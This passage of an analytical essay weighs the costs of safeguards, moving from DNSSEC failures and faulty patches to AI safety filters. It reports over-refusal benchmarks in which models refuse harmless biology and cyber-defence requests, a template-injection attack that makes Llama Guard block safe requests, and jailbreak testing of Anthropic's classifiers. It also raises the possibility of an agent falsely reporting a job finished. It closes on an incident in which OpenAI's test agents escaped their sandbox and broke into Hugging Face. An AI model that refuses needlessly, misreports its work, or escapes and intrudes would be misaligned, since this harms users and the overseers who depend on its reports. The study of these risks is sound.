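### Protection that is missing without anybody noticing

In *A Longitudinal, End-to-End View of the DNSSEC Ecosystem* (2017), Chung, van Rijswijk-Deij and colleagues looked for less visible failures by following every domain with DNSSEC under .com, .net and .org for 21 months. They found that 31% did not publish all the records a resolver needs to verify them. Most of these domains lacked a fingerprint of their key in the parent zone.

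Resolvers treat such a domain as unsigned, as they did with .al. Slack deliberately kept its domain in this state while it tested its signatures. An owner who leaves a domain this way by accident does the work of signing it but gets no protection, and visitors see no errors to report.

Chung and colleagues also tested more than 59,000 resolvers. Of these, 82% requested signatures, but only 12% of those that requested them checked them. The rest received the larger, signed answers, with the risk of failure that Lian and colleagues had measured, but did not use the signatures.

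A resolver rejects a forged answer only if both it and the domain handle DNSSEC correctly. Multiplying the figures (0.69 × 0.82 × 0.12) gives a little under 7%, so DNSSEC would have protected about one in 15 random pairings of a resolver with a domain that uses DNSSEC. This is only a rough guide to how many people it protected, because a large public resolver serves millions of users and a small one may serve a single office.

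These figures are old, and validation has clearly grown since, but signing has grown unevenly. Lewis (2024), in *Where Did DNSSEC Go Wrong?*, cites estimates that operators have signed over 90% of the root, top-level domains and other infrastructure zones, but under 10% of zones further down the hierarchy. Current figures for how many signed domains have an incomplete chain are harder to find. In CircleID's *The Case for Longitudinal DNSSEC Data*, the software engineer Muhammad Shahzaib points out that good tools exist to inspect one domain at one moment, but very little records how signed domains change from week to week. He thinks this is partly why the same few kinds of failure recur.

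Security products that inspect encrypted web traffic, such as some antivirus programs and company firewalls, can fail silently in a more harmful way. The product opens its own encrypted connection to the website, reads the traffic, and passes it to the browser over a second encrypted connection. The browser can check only the second connection, so it still shows the usual sign of security even if the product accepts a false certificate or uses weak encryption on the first.

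Durumeric, Ma and colleagues worked out how to detect these products from the website's side for *The Security Impact of HTTPS Interception* (2017). Every browser opens an encrypted connection in a characteristic way, so a connection that claims to come from Firefox but opens differently has probably passed through something else. They applied the test to nearly eight billion connections:

| Where they measured | Connections intercepted | Intercepted connections that became less secure |
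|---|---|---|
| Firefox update servers | 4.0% | 97% |
| Popular online shops | 6.2% | 32% |
| Cloudflare, US traffic | 10.9% | 54% |

Durumeric and colleagues examined popular products directly and found that nearly all reduced the security of connections and many introduced severe vulnerabilities. This shows that V, the expected loss from new holes, was well above zero for a class of safeguards. It doesn't show net harm, because the researchers did not count the malicious downloads the products caught. But a product can inspect traffic without weakening the connection, so much of the risk to customers was unnecessary.

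### What a list of outages can show

The longest record of visible DNSSEC failures is IANIX's *Major DNSSEC Outages and Validation Failures*, which goes back to 2009. Its December 2025 edition says it includes only failures that could affect a significant number of domains or users. It omits "smaller" ones, such as that of the pizza chain Domino's, because they are too frequent to mention. But it holds technical and media organisations "to a higher standard", so it includes many tiny sites, such as dnssec-name-and-shame.com and the personal site danyork.com. These rules let the editor, a critic of DNSSEC, decide which failures count.

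It contains about 220 entries for top-level domains, including 32 for 2017, 17 of them for Madagascar's .mg. It has five for 2023, none for 2024 and two for 2025. Taken at face value, these totals would mean that DNSSEC had become much more reliable.

The totals don't support that, because the list is incomplete. Shahzaib describes an outage on 30 January 2024, when a fault in key-generating software made Russia's .ru domain unavailable for several hours. The December 2025 edition does not mention this outage, although it is one of the largest DNSSEC failures on record. The drop after 2020 may be partly because the editor had less time or fewer sources. IANIX says archives it relied on have lost data or gone offline.

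The list also doesn't show how many domains had DNSSEC without a failure. In 2017, which looks like the worst year, it includes failures at 15 top-level domains. Well over 1,000 had DNSSEC by then, so about one in a hundred had a listed failure. That is still a lot for domains on which thousands or millions of others depend, but a page filled with outages makes failures look much more common.

IANIX puts the median length of an outage at eight days but doesn't explain how it calculated this. The best-known outages were much shorter. The one at .de lasted about three hours, Slack's lasted 24, and one at New Zealand's .nz in May 2023 lasted about 13. The .nz outage happened because staff replaced a key using an old timetable, although the storage period for fingerprints had grown from an hour to a day. IANIX's long outages are mostly at obscure domains, such as gatrees.gov, which had been failing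 for 3,116 days. Hardly anybody uses a domain that can stay broken for eight years, so a median that gives such domains equal weight is a poor measure of the harm.

Nosyk, Korczyński and Duda came closer to covering every registered name in *Extended DNS Errors* (2023). They looked up more than 303 million names through Cloudflare's resolver, and 17.7 million, or nearly 6%, triggered an error code. The most common problems included failed DNSSEC signature checks and name servers that did not answer for the zones assigned to them. The total therefore includes faults unrelated to DNSSEC, and it again counts unused names the same as used ones. The codes also don't reliably identify causes. In 94% of the researchers' test cases, seven resolver programs and services did not all return the same code.

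### How often fixes are faulty

Urgent safeguards are often repairs, which can themselves be faulty. Beattie and colleagues found that 18% of security patches were revised or withdrawn, but their sample was only 112 patches. In *How Do Fixes Become Bugs?* (2011), Yin, Yuan and colleagues studied fixes to four large operating systems, including Linux and FreeBSD. Depending on the system, at least 14.8% to 24.4% of the sampled fixes for faults found after release were wrong and affected users. About 43% of the wrong fixes they examined caused crashes, data corruption, security holes or similarly serious problems.

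Li and Paxson's *A Large-Scale Empirical Study of Security Patches* (2017) is closer to the subject, covering more than 4,000 fixes for over 3,000 vulnerabilities in 682 open-source projects. Nearly 5% of security fixes harmed the software, and 7% failed to fix the vulnerability completely. Security fixes also changed less code than other repairs, which may partly explain why the rate is lower than Yin and colleagues' figures, though the two studies used different samples and definitions.

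Combining Li and Paxson's figure with the rule from Beattie and colleagues gives a rough idea of when to wait. Suppose cleaning up after a break-in costs ten times as much as recovering from a bad patch, and installing the patch costs almost nothing. If the patch has a 5% risk of causing harm, waiting is justified only while the chance of a break-in is below 0.5%. During an attack like the one on React, the chance of a break-in at a vulnerable public website would exceed that level within hours.

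Li and Paxson add another argument against waiting. Open-source developers often publish the corrected code weeks or months before they announce the weakness or distribute the fix. An attacker who reads the code can work out the weakness and attack systems whose owners don't yet know they need the fix.

Neither study gives separate failure rates for hurried and unhurried fixes. Yin and colleagues mention tight schedules as a reason that fixes go wrong, but they measured experience. They found that developers who had never touched the files before wrote 27% of the wrong fixes. A project might give a fix to someone unfamiliar with the code because time is short, or because no one else is available. In either case, a review by someone who knows the code might prevent more faults than an extra week of testing.

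More recent evidence on incomplete fixes comes from Maddie Stone of Google, who reported in *The Ups and Downs of 0-days* (2023) that 41 previously unknown flaws were detected in attacks in 2022. More than 40% were variants of flaws already reported, so a more thorough first repair could have prevented some of these attacks. But the sample includes only flaws that attackers exploited, so it can't show what share of all fixes are incomplete.

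### Whether DNSSEC has stopped any attacks

Critics of DNSSEC point to its long record of outages and say it is known to have stopped almost no attacks. Thomas Ptacek's 2015 essay "Against DNSSEC", the best-known case against it, argues that secure internet protocols already assume a name lookup may return a false address, so securing the lookup adds little.

Ptacek's *Questions and Answers from "Against DNSSEC"* adds that the protection usually extends only as far as the resolver. The resolver checks the signature, but the user's device normally does not, so an attacker between them can still change the answer. Google added DNSSEC support to Chromium, the basis of its Chrome browser, but later withdrew it, and Mozilla shelved a related project for Firefox.

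In "Calling time on DNSSEC?" (2024), Geoff Huston, chief scientist at APNIC, drew a similar conclusion from the adoption figures. Most domain owners still did not sign their domains after about three decades of work, and he suggested that the effort might be better spent elsewhere. Owners who sign bear the cost and the risk of a mistake, while web users can already rely on certificates. Like Hoffman, Huston was weighing the costs and benefits to the owner.

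Lewis, who helped design DNSSEC, answered that the economics are "undeniably" against it but that its design is also much to blame. In the 1990s engineers did not trust internet-connected servers with private keys, so they had zone owners sign every answer in advance, including proofs that a name doesn't exist. That made the proofs large and complicated. The engineers also expected adoption to spread up from the bottom of the hierarchy and gave little thought to coordination between a zone and its parent, which is where the rollover at .al failed.

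In his account, slow development also failed to expose problems. The designers held workshops with server operators for five years, but the participants were experts who could write code to work around difficulties. Lewis thinks this made the designers overconfident, so they blamed later problems on poor education or tools. The workshops, like DENIC's months of tests with a single hardware module, left out the conditions in which the problems would arise.

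*Common Beliefs About DNSSEC Put to the Test* (CircleID, 2026) focuses on defending DNSSEC's reputation. In it, Barbara Jantzen of deSEC, a non-profit that promotes DNSSEC, writes that the IANIX list and Ptacek's essay gave the protocol a lasting bad image that current practice no longer justifies. She calls the list "more of a discourse than a documentation" and asks for relative numbers and causes. More than 60 people in the industry endorsed the article. Her request is reasonable, since the list omits the .ru outage and has many entries for Madagascar, but better data on outages would not show how many attacks DNSSEC prevents.

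Defenders of DNSSEC often reply that nobody can count attacks that did not happen. Blocked attacks are indeed hard to count, because a resolver returns the same general error for a forgery as for an expired signature, and few operators investigate individual errors. Attackers may also not try if they know a domain is signed. So a lack of recorded cases of DNSSEC stopping an attack is weak evidence against it, nor does it support DNSSEC, since a safeguard that prevented nothing would leave the same record.

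Attacks on unsigned domains show what can happen without DNS signatures. In April 2018, attackers diverted traffic meant for Amazon's DNS servers for about two hours. They sent visitors of MyEtherWallet, a cryptocurrency site with an unsigned domain, to a copy that stole about $150,000. Signatures would have blocked the false DNS answers for visitors whose resolvers checked them. Browsers also showed visitors a certificate warning, but the victims clicked past it.

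Researchers at CERT/CC, an American computer security centre, reported in 2014 that attackers had probably inserted false mail server addresses into resolvers' caches. But most domains are still not signed with DNSSEC, and if forging their addresses were common and profitable, there should be far more known victims. Either such attacks are rare, or certificates stop most of them, or the victims don't find out. In the first two cases, DNSSEC would add little protection for an ordinary website.

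DNSSEC also has at least one reported success. In late 2018 and early 2019, attackers took over domain names by stealing the logins used to manage them. One target was Packet Clearing House, a non-profit that runs DNS servers for many countries. Its director, Bill Woodcock, told the journalist Brian Krebs that DNSSEC had almost completely blocked the attack (*A Deep Dive on the Recent Widespread DNS Hijacking Attacks*, 2019). The attackers still captured the email passwords of two travelling employees, because their hotels' networks made their phones use resolvers that did not check DNSSEC signatures.

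Woodcock's organisation has a stake in DNSSEC, but he was describing an attack on his own staff and admitted that it partly succeeded. The signatures helped because the attackers changed the server addresses but left the fingerprint in place. An attacker with the same access can usually delete the fingerprint too, and resolvers then accept the domain as unsigned once their stored copies expire. DNSSEC is therefore a strong defence against someone who can only forge answers on the network but a weak one against anyone who controls the owner's account.

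Signed route authorisations, which the attacker on Orange España misused, are part of a system called RPKI, and there is much better evidence of what they block. *RPKI Now Protects 70% of Internet Routes*, by IPinfo, a company that sells internet data, compares how far different routes spread. A typical route reaches 596 of the company's observation points if it has an authorisation, 595 if it has none, and two if it fails the check. Among routes that fail because the wrong network announced the addresses, 71% reach only one observation point.

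Outsiders can see where a false route stops because it has to spread across the internet to do much damage. A forged DNS answer goes to a single resolver, so outsiders can't see whether it arrives or fails. Even for routes, the figures count blocked announcements rather than prevented attacks, and some of those announcements were simple mistakes. For example, the Italian operator WIND TRE announced 34 routes within its own address space that went against its authorisations.

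IPinfo's figures also show how much the choice of unit can matter. Spain has the highest share of invalid routes, at 28.2%. When IPinfo counted addresses instead and accounted for how many observation points saw each route, Spain's share fell to 0.057%. A count of DNSSEC outages might also shrink if it were weighted by the number of people who lost access, or it might grow, since outages at .ru and .de would outweigh those at hundreds of small sites.

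### Replacing the root key

Every validating resolver starts its checks from the root's public key, so a mistake in replacing that key could cut off more people than any other DNSSEC failure. A resolver without the new key can't verify any answer, so its users can't look up any domain name. The root's operators have replaced the key twice, very slowly each time.

The operators publish the new key long before they use it, and sign it with the old one. After a resolver has detected the new key for 30 days, it adds it to the keys it trusts. This update can fail silently, for instance if the resolver's software isn't allowed to write to the file where it keeps its keys. The resolver then works normally until the operators switch to the new key.

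For the first replacement, the operators published the new key on 11 July 2017 and planned to switch on 11 October. Some resolvers had begun to report which keys they trusted, and CircleID's *A Closer Look at Postponing of Root Zone KSK Rollover Decision* (2017) charts those reports. The number of resolvers reporting only the old key fell sharply on 10 August, when the 30 days ended, but not to zero. ICANN postponed the change on 27 September.

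The reports were poor evidence. Wessels and Arends (2026) recall in *The 2024-2026 Root Zone KSK Rollover* that the reports came from a small group of resolvers. Some named keys the root had never used, and others contradicted each other, perhaps because several resolvers shared one address. Nobody could tell how many people would lose access. But waiting carried little risk, because there was no sign that anyone was close to breaking the old key. ICANN and Verisign, which helps maintain the root, used the extra year to contact software developers who had not included the new key and operators whose resolvers did not trust it.

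By October 2018, about 16% of users relied on resolvers that checked signatures. Browser tests similar to those of Lian and colleagues suggested that the switch to a new DNS root key might affect between 0.1% and 0.2% of all users, or several million people. Wessels and Arends, who work for the two organisations that carried out the switch, reported that it caused only a few disruptions. ESNOG's *Rotación 2026 de la llave raíz del DNS*, a presentation to Spanish network operators, mentions visible problems at a medium-sized Irish internet provider.

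The delay probably helped, because the operators found and contacted people who weren't ready. But the root also has unusually skilled staff, and nobody knows how many people would have lost access if the key had changed in 2017. Comparing the root with .al, where the authority withdrew the old key at once, can't separate the effect of the extra time from that of a workable plan.

The operators did not find every problem in the extra year. When they marked the old key as revoked in January 2019, some resolvers began requesting the root's keys repeatedly. Verisign reported that these requests rose to 75 times their earlier level and made up about 7% of all traffic at the root servers it runs. They fell after the operators removed the old key from the root on 22 March. Wessels (2019), in *Unexpected Effects of the 2018 Root Zone KSK Rollover*, thought that the revoked key had triggered the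 behaviour, though nobody yet understood why. The servers had enough capacity for the extra traffic, so it did not cause an outage.

Replacing keys slowly is also risky. Huston (2026) explains in *Rolling the Root Key* that the longer a key stays in use, the longer an attacker has to break it. After 2018, the operators planned to replace the root key every three years, but the pandemic disrupted the ceremonies at which staff handle it. Then they had to retire a key they had created in 2023, because support for the hardware that protected it was ending. As a result, the key that came into use in 2018 stayed in use for eight years. Nobody is known to have broken it, so the delay seems to have done no harm, but the operators couldn't have known that beforehand.

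The next key appeared in the root in January 2025, 21 months before its planned use. By July 2026, more than 95% of the resolvers that reported their keys trusted it, close to the figure at the same stage of the first replacement. ICANN still told administrators to check by hand. About 3.5% of reporting resolvers still held the original 2010 key, which the operators had revoked seven years earlier. If somebody broke that key, those resolvers might accept forged answers.

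The switch took place on 11 October 2026 at 14:00 UTC. According to JPRS's *ICANNが新KSKへの切り替え完了と、今後の予定を発表* (2026), a notice from the registry for Japan's .jp, ICANN announced on 15 October that the switch had gone as planned and said it was assessing reports that some systems had been affected. The notice doesn't give the number of systems or users. The operators plan to revoke the old key on 11 January 2027, and it was this same step that set off the flood of requests in 2019.

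## Tests of AI safety filters and their wrongful refusals

Researchers can rarely count the attacks that DNSSEC has stopped, but AI safety filters are much easier to test. A researcher can write plainly harmless requests and dangerous ones, send them to a model, and see which it answers. The results give estimates of both F, the false positives, and S, the attacks stopped, in the formula for net harm, at least for the requests tested.

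### How researchers count wrongful refusals

Tests for wrongful refusals use harmless requests that look dangerous, because models rarely refuse requests that are obviously harmless. XSTest, which Paul Röttger and colleagues published in 2023, was the first dedicated collection of such requests. Its 250 handwritten safe prompts cover ten categories and include a question about how to "kill" a running computer program. It also has matching unsafe prompts. OR-Bench, by Justin Cui and colleagues, followed in 2024 with 80,000 prompts.

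Somebody then has to decide whether each answer is a refusal. People can read 250 answers but not 80,000, so most researchers have another language model act as judge. From its verdicts they calculate two rates:

- over-refusal rate = the share of harmless requests that the model refuses
- harmful compliance rate = the share of dangerous requests that get an unsafe answer

Al Hasan and Biswas (2026), in *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff*, measured both rates for 21 models that anyone can download and run. Most were small or a few years old. These are some of their results on OR-Bench:

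| Model | Harmless requests refused | Dangerous requests answered unsafely |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.8% | 0.2% |
| Falcon-3-7B | 9.5% | 0.0% |
| Llama-3-8B | 11.1% | 0.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 0.3% | 29.7% |
| Airavata-7B | 40.7% | 11.7% |

Across all 21 models, the correlation between refusing harmless requests and helping with dangerous ones was −0.03, so one rate did not predict the other. When Cui and colleagues tested 32 models on OR-Bench, however, the safer models also refused more harmless requests. The two studies covered different models, and both compared products from different developers. Making a single filter stricter still produces more false positives. But Airavata refused more harmless requests than Qwen and also helped with more dangerous ones, so a developer with a poor filter may be able to reduce wrongful refusals without giving up any protection.

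The over-refusal figures are more reliable than the figures for harmful answers. Al Hasan and Biswas used two judge models from different families, whose ratings mostly matched on refusals of harmless requests but often differed on whether an answer was harmful.

Some of the refusals affected people the safeguard was meant to protect. In a test set about hate speech, Llama-3.1-8B refused 16% of the harmless prompts that mentioned Jewish people. In one example, a user said they were proud to be Jewish, and Llama-3-8B replied that it couldn't provide a response that might seem discriminatory.

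### Ordinary requests and borderline ones

A filter's false positive rate depends heavily on who is using it. In *Gandalf the Red*, Pfister, Volhejn and colleagues (2025) tested this with chatbots that guarded a secret password. Their strongest defence combined detailed instructions to the model, a second call to the same model to check each exchange, and a rule that blocked any message containing the word "password" or "secret". They sent it 1,000 ordinary chatbot prompts and 60 harmless ones they had written to trigger it.

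| Model behind the defence | Ordinary prompts blocked | Borderline prompts blocked |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 11.0% | 42.0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 2.2% | 32.2% |
| GPT-4 | 1.9% | 26.3% |

With GPT-4, a borderline prompt was about 14 times as likely to be blocked as an ordinary one. A company that tested the defence on general chat would expect few complaints, and might then install it on an IT help desk, where borderline prompts, such as questions about passwords, are common.

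The word rule caused most of the wrongful refusals. Combined with a one-line instruction to GPT-4, it blocked 26.3% of the borderline prompts, the same share as the full defence. Replacing it with the checking model reduced that to 3.5%. Somebody under attack can write a word rule in a minute, but it will block a user who wants advice on protecting a password. Pfister and colleagues warn against using their results to rank types of defence, because they put more work into some than into others.

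Even 1.9% adds up over a conversation. If each message has an independent 1.9% chance of being wrongly blocked, about 32% of 20-message conversations run into at least one block. Pfister and colleagues therefore count whole conversations, and they argue that developers should judge security and usefulness together with a single score:

score = (1 − w) × security + w × usefulness

Security here is the share of attackers who fail, and usefulness is the share of legitimate conversations that finish without a block. The developer chooses w, the weight given to usefulness, between 0 and 1. At w = 0, only security counts, so the best defence blocks everything. When Pfister and colleagues tried every way of combining three defences, no combination scored higher at w = 0.25 than blocking a message if any one defence flagged it. At w = 0.75, that rule scored 0.68, while a more lenient combination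 scored 0.85.

The score makes it harder for a developer to advertise a filter's catch rate and leave out its false positives. But it uses shares, so it doesn't account for the base rate unless the developer adjusts w for it. The developer also chooses w alone, although users bear much of the harm from a false positive. Counting blocks also leaves out some of what users lose. Pfister and colleagues found that detailed security instructions made the model's ordinary answers shorter, even when it refused nothing.

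### Harmless biology requests in 2026

More recent models have been just as uneven. In *RefusalBench*, Weidener, Brkić and colleagues (2026) tested 19 of them in May 2026 on questions about designing proteins, a routine part of drug research. They wrote 47 sets of three prompts, changing only the target within each set. One set asks for a protein that binds tightly to a human protein involved in cancer, then to one from the tuberculosis bacterium, then to a bacterial toxin on an American government list of dangerous agents. They called these levels benign, borderline and dual-use, the last meaning that the work could serve either medicine or weapons.

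The test also includes 15 prompts that explicitly ask for help making something more harmful, which any model should refuse. Each model received every prompt five times.

| Model | Benign prompts refused | Dual-use prompts refused | Plainly harmful prompts refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.6 | 91.5% | 95.3% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 76.6% | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-5.5 | 57.9% | 87.7% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 33.3% | 100% | 100% |
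| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 3.8% | 17.0% | 96.0% |
| Grok 4.20 | 3.0% | 81.7% | 100% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 0.4% | 0.9% | 1.3% |

Weidener and colleagues rank the models by subtracting the share of benign prompts refused from the share of dual-use prompts refused. Grok comes first on that measure and Gemini does badly. But the measure counts every refusal of a dual-use prompt as a success, even though these prompts describe legitimate research. For example, a protein that binds to a toxin might become an antidote. If the plainly harmful prompts replace the dual-use ones, Gemini comes close to Grok, because it refused 96% of the harmful prompts and only 3.8% of the benign ones. Which model looks best therefore depends on whether a biologist should get help with toxins at all, and counting refusals can't answer that question.

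The clearest sign of needless refusals is the change between two versions of Claude. Opus 4.7 refused 23 prompts that Opus 4.6 had answered, 21 of them benign, and answered none that Opus 4.6 had refused. Weidener and colleagues conclude that the tightening increased wrongful refusals without catching more harmful requests.

RefusalBench could not show whether a stricter filter improved safety, since Opus 4.6 already refused every dual-use and plainly harmful prompt in the test. Attackers usually disguise what they want, and RefusalBench contains only undisguised requests. A stricter filter might have stopped more of the disguised ones, but Anthropic would have to show that it did, because the harm to biologists is plain. Together, the four Claude models in the test refused 84% of requests to redesign a harmless human enzyme.

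Nearly all of Claude's refusals came with the same stated reason, a breach of safety policy. Weidener and colleagues take this as a sign that a filter around the model produced the refusals, so they describe their results as a test of the service customers receive rather than of the model's own judgement.

A wrongful refusal does more damage when software makes the request, because one refusal can stop every later step in an automated chain. Weidener and colleagues cite another test of automated protein design, in which three of six leading models refused every task. They work for the company Applied Scientific Intelligence and say they had encountered such refusals themselves, so they have a reason to care more about wrongful refusals than about the risk of misuse.

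Refusal rates also depend on the instructions given to the model along with the request. Weidener and colleagues told every model that it was a helpful computational biology research assistant. They also tried four other instructions on 36 of the prompts. The refusal rates of the two Claude models they retested changed by no more than 6.7 percentage points, but those of three models from other developers changed by 27 to 87 points. A company that builds one of those three models into its own product may get refusal rates quite different from the published ones.

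### Refusals in a cyber defence competition

*Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026), a study from the AI company Scale AI, analysed requests that people had made for their own purposes, unlike RefusalBench's prompts, which were written for a test. The 2,390 requests came from the National Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition, in which student teams defend live computer systems against professional attackers who have permission to break in. Of the three 2024 models studied, Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused 19.5% of the requests, GPT-4o 10.2% and Llama-3.3-70B 6.6%.

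The overall rate was 12.2%, or 291 refusals, but it varied widely by task:

| Task | Requests refused |
|---|---|
| System hardening (closing off weak settings) | 43.8% |
| Malware analysis (working out what a hostile program does) | 34.3% |
| Vulnerability assessment (looking for weaknesses) | 22.7% |
| Incident response (dealing with a break-in) | 18.9% |
| Log analysis (reading records of activity) | 0% |

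Defenders have to talk about attacks, so their questions often resemble an attacker's. Campbell and colleagues searched the requests for 11 terms, including "exploit", "payload" and "shell". The models refused 30.5% of the requests that contained at least one of these terms and 11.2% of the rest.

Campbell and colleagues describe the remaining requests as "semantically equivalent", but they did not compare matched pairs. A student who writes "exploit" may well be asking for something riskier than a student who doesn't. The researchers say they also reworded refused requests to remove such terms, but the instructions and results they give are about statements of authorisation instead.

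Only about one in eight refusals came from requests containing any of the 11 terms. Based on the published percentages, about 120 of the 2,390 requests contained one, and these produced about 37 of the 291 refusals.

Campbell and colleagues found further evidence of this when they trained programs to predict which requests the models would refuse. A program that checked only whether a request contained one of the terms or a claim of authorisation scored 0.57, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. One that used a numerical summary of the whole request's meaning scored 0.83. The models were apparently reacting to what a request was about, so a defender can't avoid refusals just by learning which words to leave out.

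### Why saying "I'm authorised" didn't help

Surprisingly, the models refused students more often when they explained themselves. They refused 21.8% of requests that included a phrase such as "blue team" (the defending side) or "authorized", compared with 11.6% of other requests. Campbell and colleagues suggest that the explanation marks a request as sensitive, or that the models have learned to treat it as a sign of an attack because attackers often make the same claim.

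The researchers then had the explanations removed and sent the requests again, and the refusal rate fell to 13.7%. This is better evidence than the first comparison because the tasks stayed the same, but the requests they describe rewording were ones that a model had already refused. A model's answers vary between attempts, so some of those requests would probably have succeeded the second time without any change. The category is also broad, since it includes "our network" and "competition", which don't claim permission for anything.

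The highest reported refusal rate, 50%, is for requests that contained both an attack term and a sign of authorisation. The reported percentages imply that there were only about ten such requests, of which the models refused five.

A model can't check a user's claim to be a defender, and an attacker can make the same claim, so it would be reasonable for the model to ignore it. If the claim makes refusal more likely, however, the filter penalises honest users for giving context, and they will soon learn to leave it out. A service could instead verify certain customers and relax the filter for them, which would give the model better evidence than an unverified claim.

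One example in *Defensive Refusal Bias* raises a doubt about the whole data set. To train a team, a student asked Llama for a program that would try default passwords on every web application on a network. Llama refused, then helped once the request was reworded. Campbell and colleagues count the refusal as wrongful because the request came from an approved competition. But the program is an attack tool, so Llama's second answer could equally be a failure of the safeguard.

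### Whether this amounts to denial of service

Campbell and colleagues call the overall effect "safety-induced denial-of-service". In computer security, a denial of service means that legitimate users can't use a system, as when Orange España's customers lost their connections. The models in this study, however, answered almost 88% of requests, and a student who got a refusal could reword the question or try another model.

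The 12.2% is also probably too high. The researchers counted refusals with a program that searched for phrases such as "I can't help", but also for warnings that something could be used for harm. A model that gave a full answer with a warning attached could therefore count as refusing. When three of the researchers read 200 answers themselves, they found refusals in 35% of them, while the program found 50%. (Those 200 must have included far more refusals than the full set, so the same correction can't simply be applied to the 12.2%.)

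Showing that the refusals did real damage would require knowing how they affected the teams. Campbell and colleagues describe a plan to compare each team's refusal rate with its competition score, which could help show this, but they report no result. A refusal may have delayed a student by ten seconds or let an attacker stay in a system for an hour.

"Degraded service" would describe their data better. The stronger phrase fits some RefusalBench results, where a biologist using Opus 4.7 would have been unable to do most harmless protein-design work.

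Campbell and colleagues also argue that refusals put defenders at a disadvantage because attackers can use models without safeguards. This is a fair point for organisations that allow only one approved model, but other defenders can switch models too. Llama, which anyone can download, refused a third as often as Claude.

They worry most about automated defenders. An AI agent that meets a refusal while cleaning up after a break-in may not be able to reword its request, and it might report the job as finished when it isn't. One safeguard would then have disabled another without anyone being alerted. They didn't test any agents, so this is a plausible risk rather than a finding.

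### Locking users out on purpose

An attacker can also cause false positives deliberately. *LLM Safeguard Is a Double-Edged Sword* (Zhang, Xiong and Mao, 2025; first released in 2024) showed that adding a short piece of text to a user's requests could make a filter reject nearly all of them. Many programs insert the user's text into a stored template before sending it to the model. If an attacker can alter that template, through a software flaw or by persuading the user to download a bad one, every request carries the added text and nearly every reply is a safety refusal.

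The main target was Llama Guard, a family of filters that Meta publishes for anyone to use. These were the shares of safe requests that each system blocked, depending on what the attacker knew and where the text appeared:

| System | Attacker can study the filter's internals | Attacker can only send requests |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard | 54–96% | Not reported |
| Llama Guard 2 | 80–97% | Not reported |
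| Llama Guard 3 | 84–99% | 51–87% |
| GPT-3.5 | Not possible | 16–53% |
| GPT-4o | Not possible | 12–16% |

Each new version of Llama Guard flagged harmless requests more readily than the one before. Zhang and colleagues take this as a sign that its developers had concentrated on catching dangerous requests and paid little attention to false positives. GPT-4o, which decides for itself what to refuse, made far fewer of these mistakes. The researchers attribute this to its ability to reason, but they didn't test that explanation.

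The two technical defences tested were worse than the attack they were meant to stop. One made random changes to each request before checking it, and the other added protective text. Both made the attack less successful, but the filter then caught fewer than 30% of dangerous requests and blocked more than 10% of safe ones, even when nobody was attacking. A team that rushed out either defence after such an attack would have had a filter that hardly worked.

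They advise users to protect their software and templates in the usual ways, and to check what their program is actually sending if refusals suddenly increase. Operators could help by watching for customers whose requests all start failing at once.

The attacker needs access to the victim's computer or control of a template the victim trusts, and somebody with either can often do worse. The attack's advantage is that it is hard to recognise, since a user who gets a safety refusal will probably blame the AI company. Zhang and colleagues have seen the attack only in their own experiments, and they tested no dedicated filter newer than Llama Guard 3, from 2024, so an operator can't tell from their results whether the filters of 2026 have the same weakness.

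### How Anthropic refined its Constitutional Classifiers

Developers can greatly reduce a filter's wrongful refusals by continuing to work on it. Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers are safety filters for its Claude models, aimed mainly at requests for help with chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic writes a list of what is allowed and forbidden, which it calls a constitution, has a language model generate many examples of each, and trains the filters on them.

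The filters are meant to stop universal jailbreaks, which are ways of wording a request that get past a model's safeguards on almost any dangerous subject. In 2024, invited testers attacked a prototype filter for more than 3,000 hours without finding a universal jailbreak. But the prototype refused so many harmless requests and needed so much computing that it was impractical.

Anthropic described an improved version in January 2025 and a successor, Constitutional Classifiers++, in January 2026. The successor saves computing by running a lightweight check on every exchange and sending only the suspicious ones to a more compute-intensive classifier.

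| Version | Refusals of ordinary traffic | Extra computing | Protection Anthropic reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prototype, 2024 | Too many for practical use | Too much for practical use | No universal jailbreak in over 3,000 hours |
| January 2025 | 0.38 percentage points more than without the filter | 23.7% | Success of artificial attacks fell from 86% to 4.4% |
| January 2026 | 0.05% | About 1% | One serious weakness found in 1,700 hours |

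This is impressive progress if protection stayed about the same, but the last column doesn't establish that, because the testers, models and attack methods all changed between versions. When Anthropic opened the 2025 version to public attack that February, four people got through all eight levels of the challenge, one of them with a universal jailbreak. The 0.38-point increase was also too small to be statistically significant in Anthropic's sample, so the true figure could have been noticeably higher or lower. All of these results come from Anthropic, which makes the filters.

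A filter with a low average refusal rate can still refuse a few people very often. A rate of 0.05% is one request in 2,000. If one request in 2,000 came from a biologist designing proteins, a filter could refuse all of those requests and no others, and its rate would still be 0.05%. Anthropic's figure and the 77% of benign prompts that Opus 4.7 refused in RefusalBench can therefore both be correct. Weidener and colleagues couldn't see which filter had produced those refusals, so the refusals may not have come from this one. Anthropic would have to publish refusal rates by profession or subject to show who is affected most.

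The later versions greatly reduced F and R (the running cost) in the formula for net harm. Had Anthropic put the prototype into service in 2024, its customers would have faced the higher levels of both for months. Whether it was right to wait depends on how much dangerous help its models gave in the meantime, and Anthropic hasn't published an estimate.

This is about as close as the tests come to measuring the effect of haste. Researchers who test a finished model from outside can't see how long its developers spent on the filter or whether they were responding to an emergency. The jump in refusals from Opus 4.6 to Opus 4.7 could have come from a hurried precaution or from a considered decision to accept more false positives as the models became better at biology, and the test results would be the same in either case.

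## What incidents show about AI safety filters and monitors in use

Tests like RefusalBench count refusals, but they can't measure how much a refusal harms someone who needs the answer urgently. In July 2026, Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets for download, ran into refusals while investigating a break-in to its own systems.

### Blocked in the middle of an investigation

The intruders were AI agents that OpenAI was testing on ExploitGym, a set of exercises in which a model writes working attacks on flawed software. To measure the most its models could do, OpenAI had reduced their refusals and left out the classifiers that normally stop high-risk hacking (OpenAI, 2026). The agents escaped from the test environment through an unknown flaw in the program they used to install software, then broke into Hugging Face to steal the solutions to the exercises.

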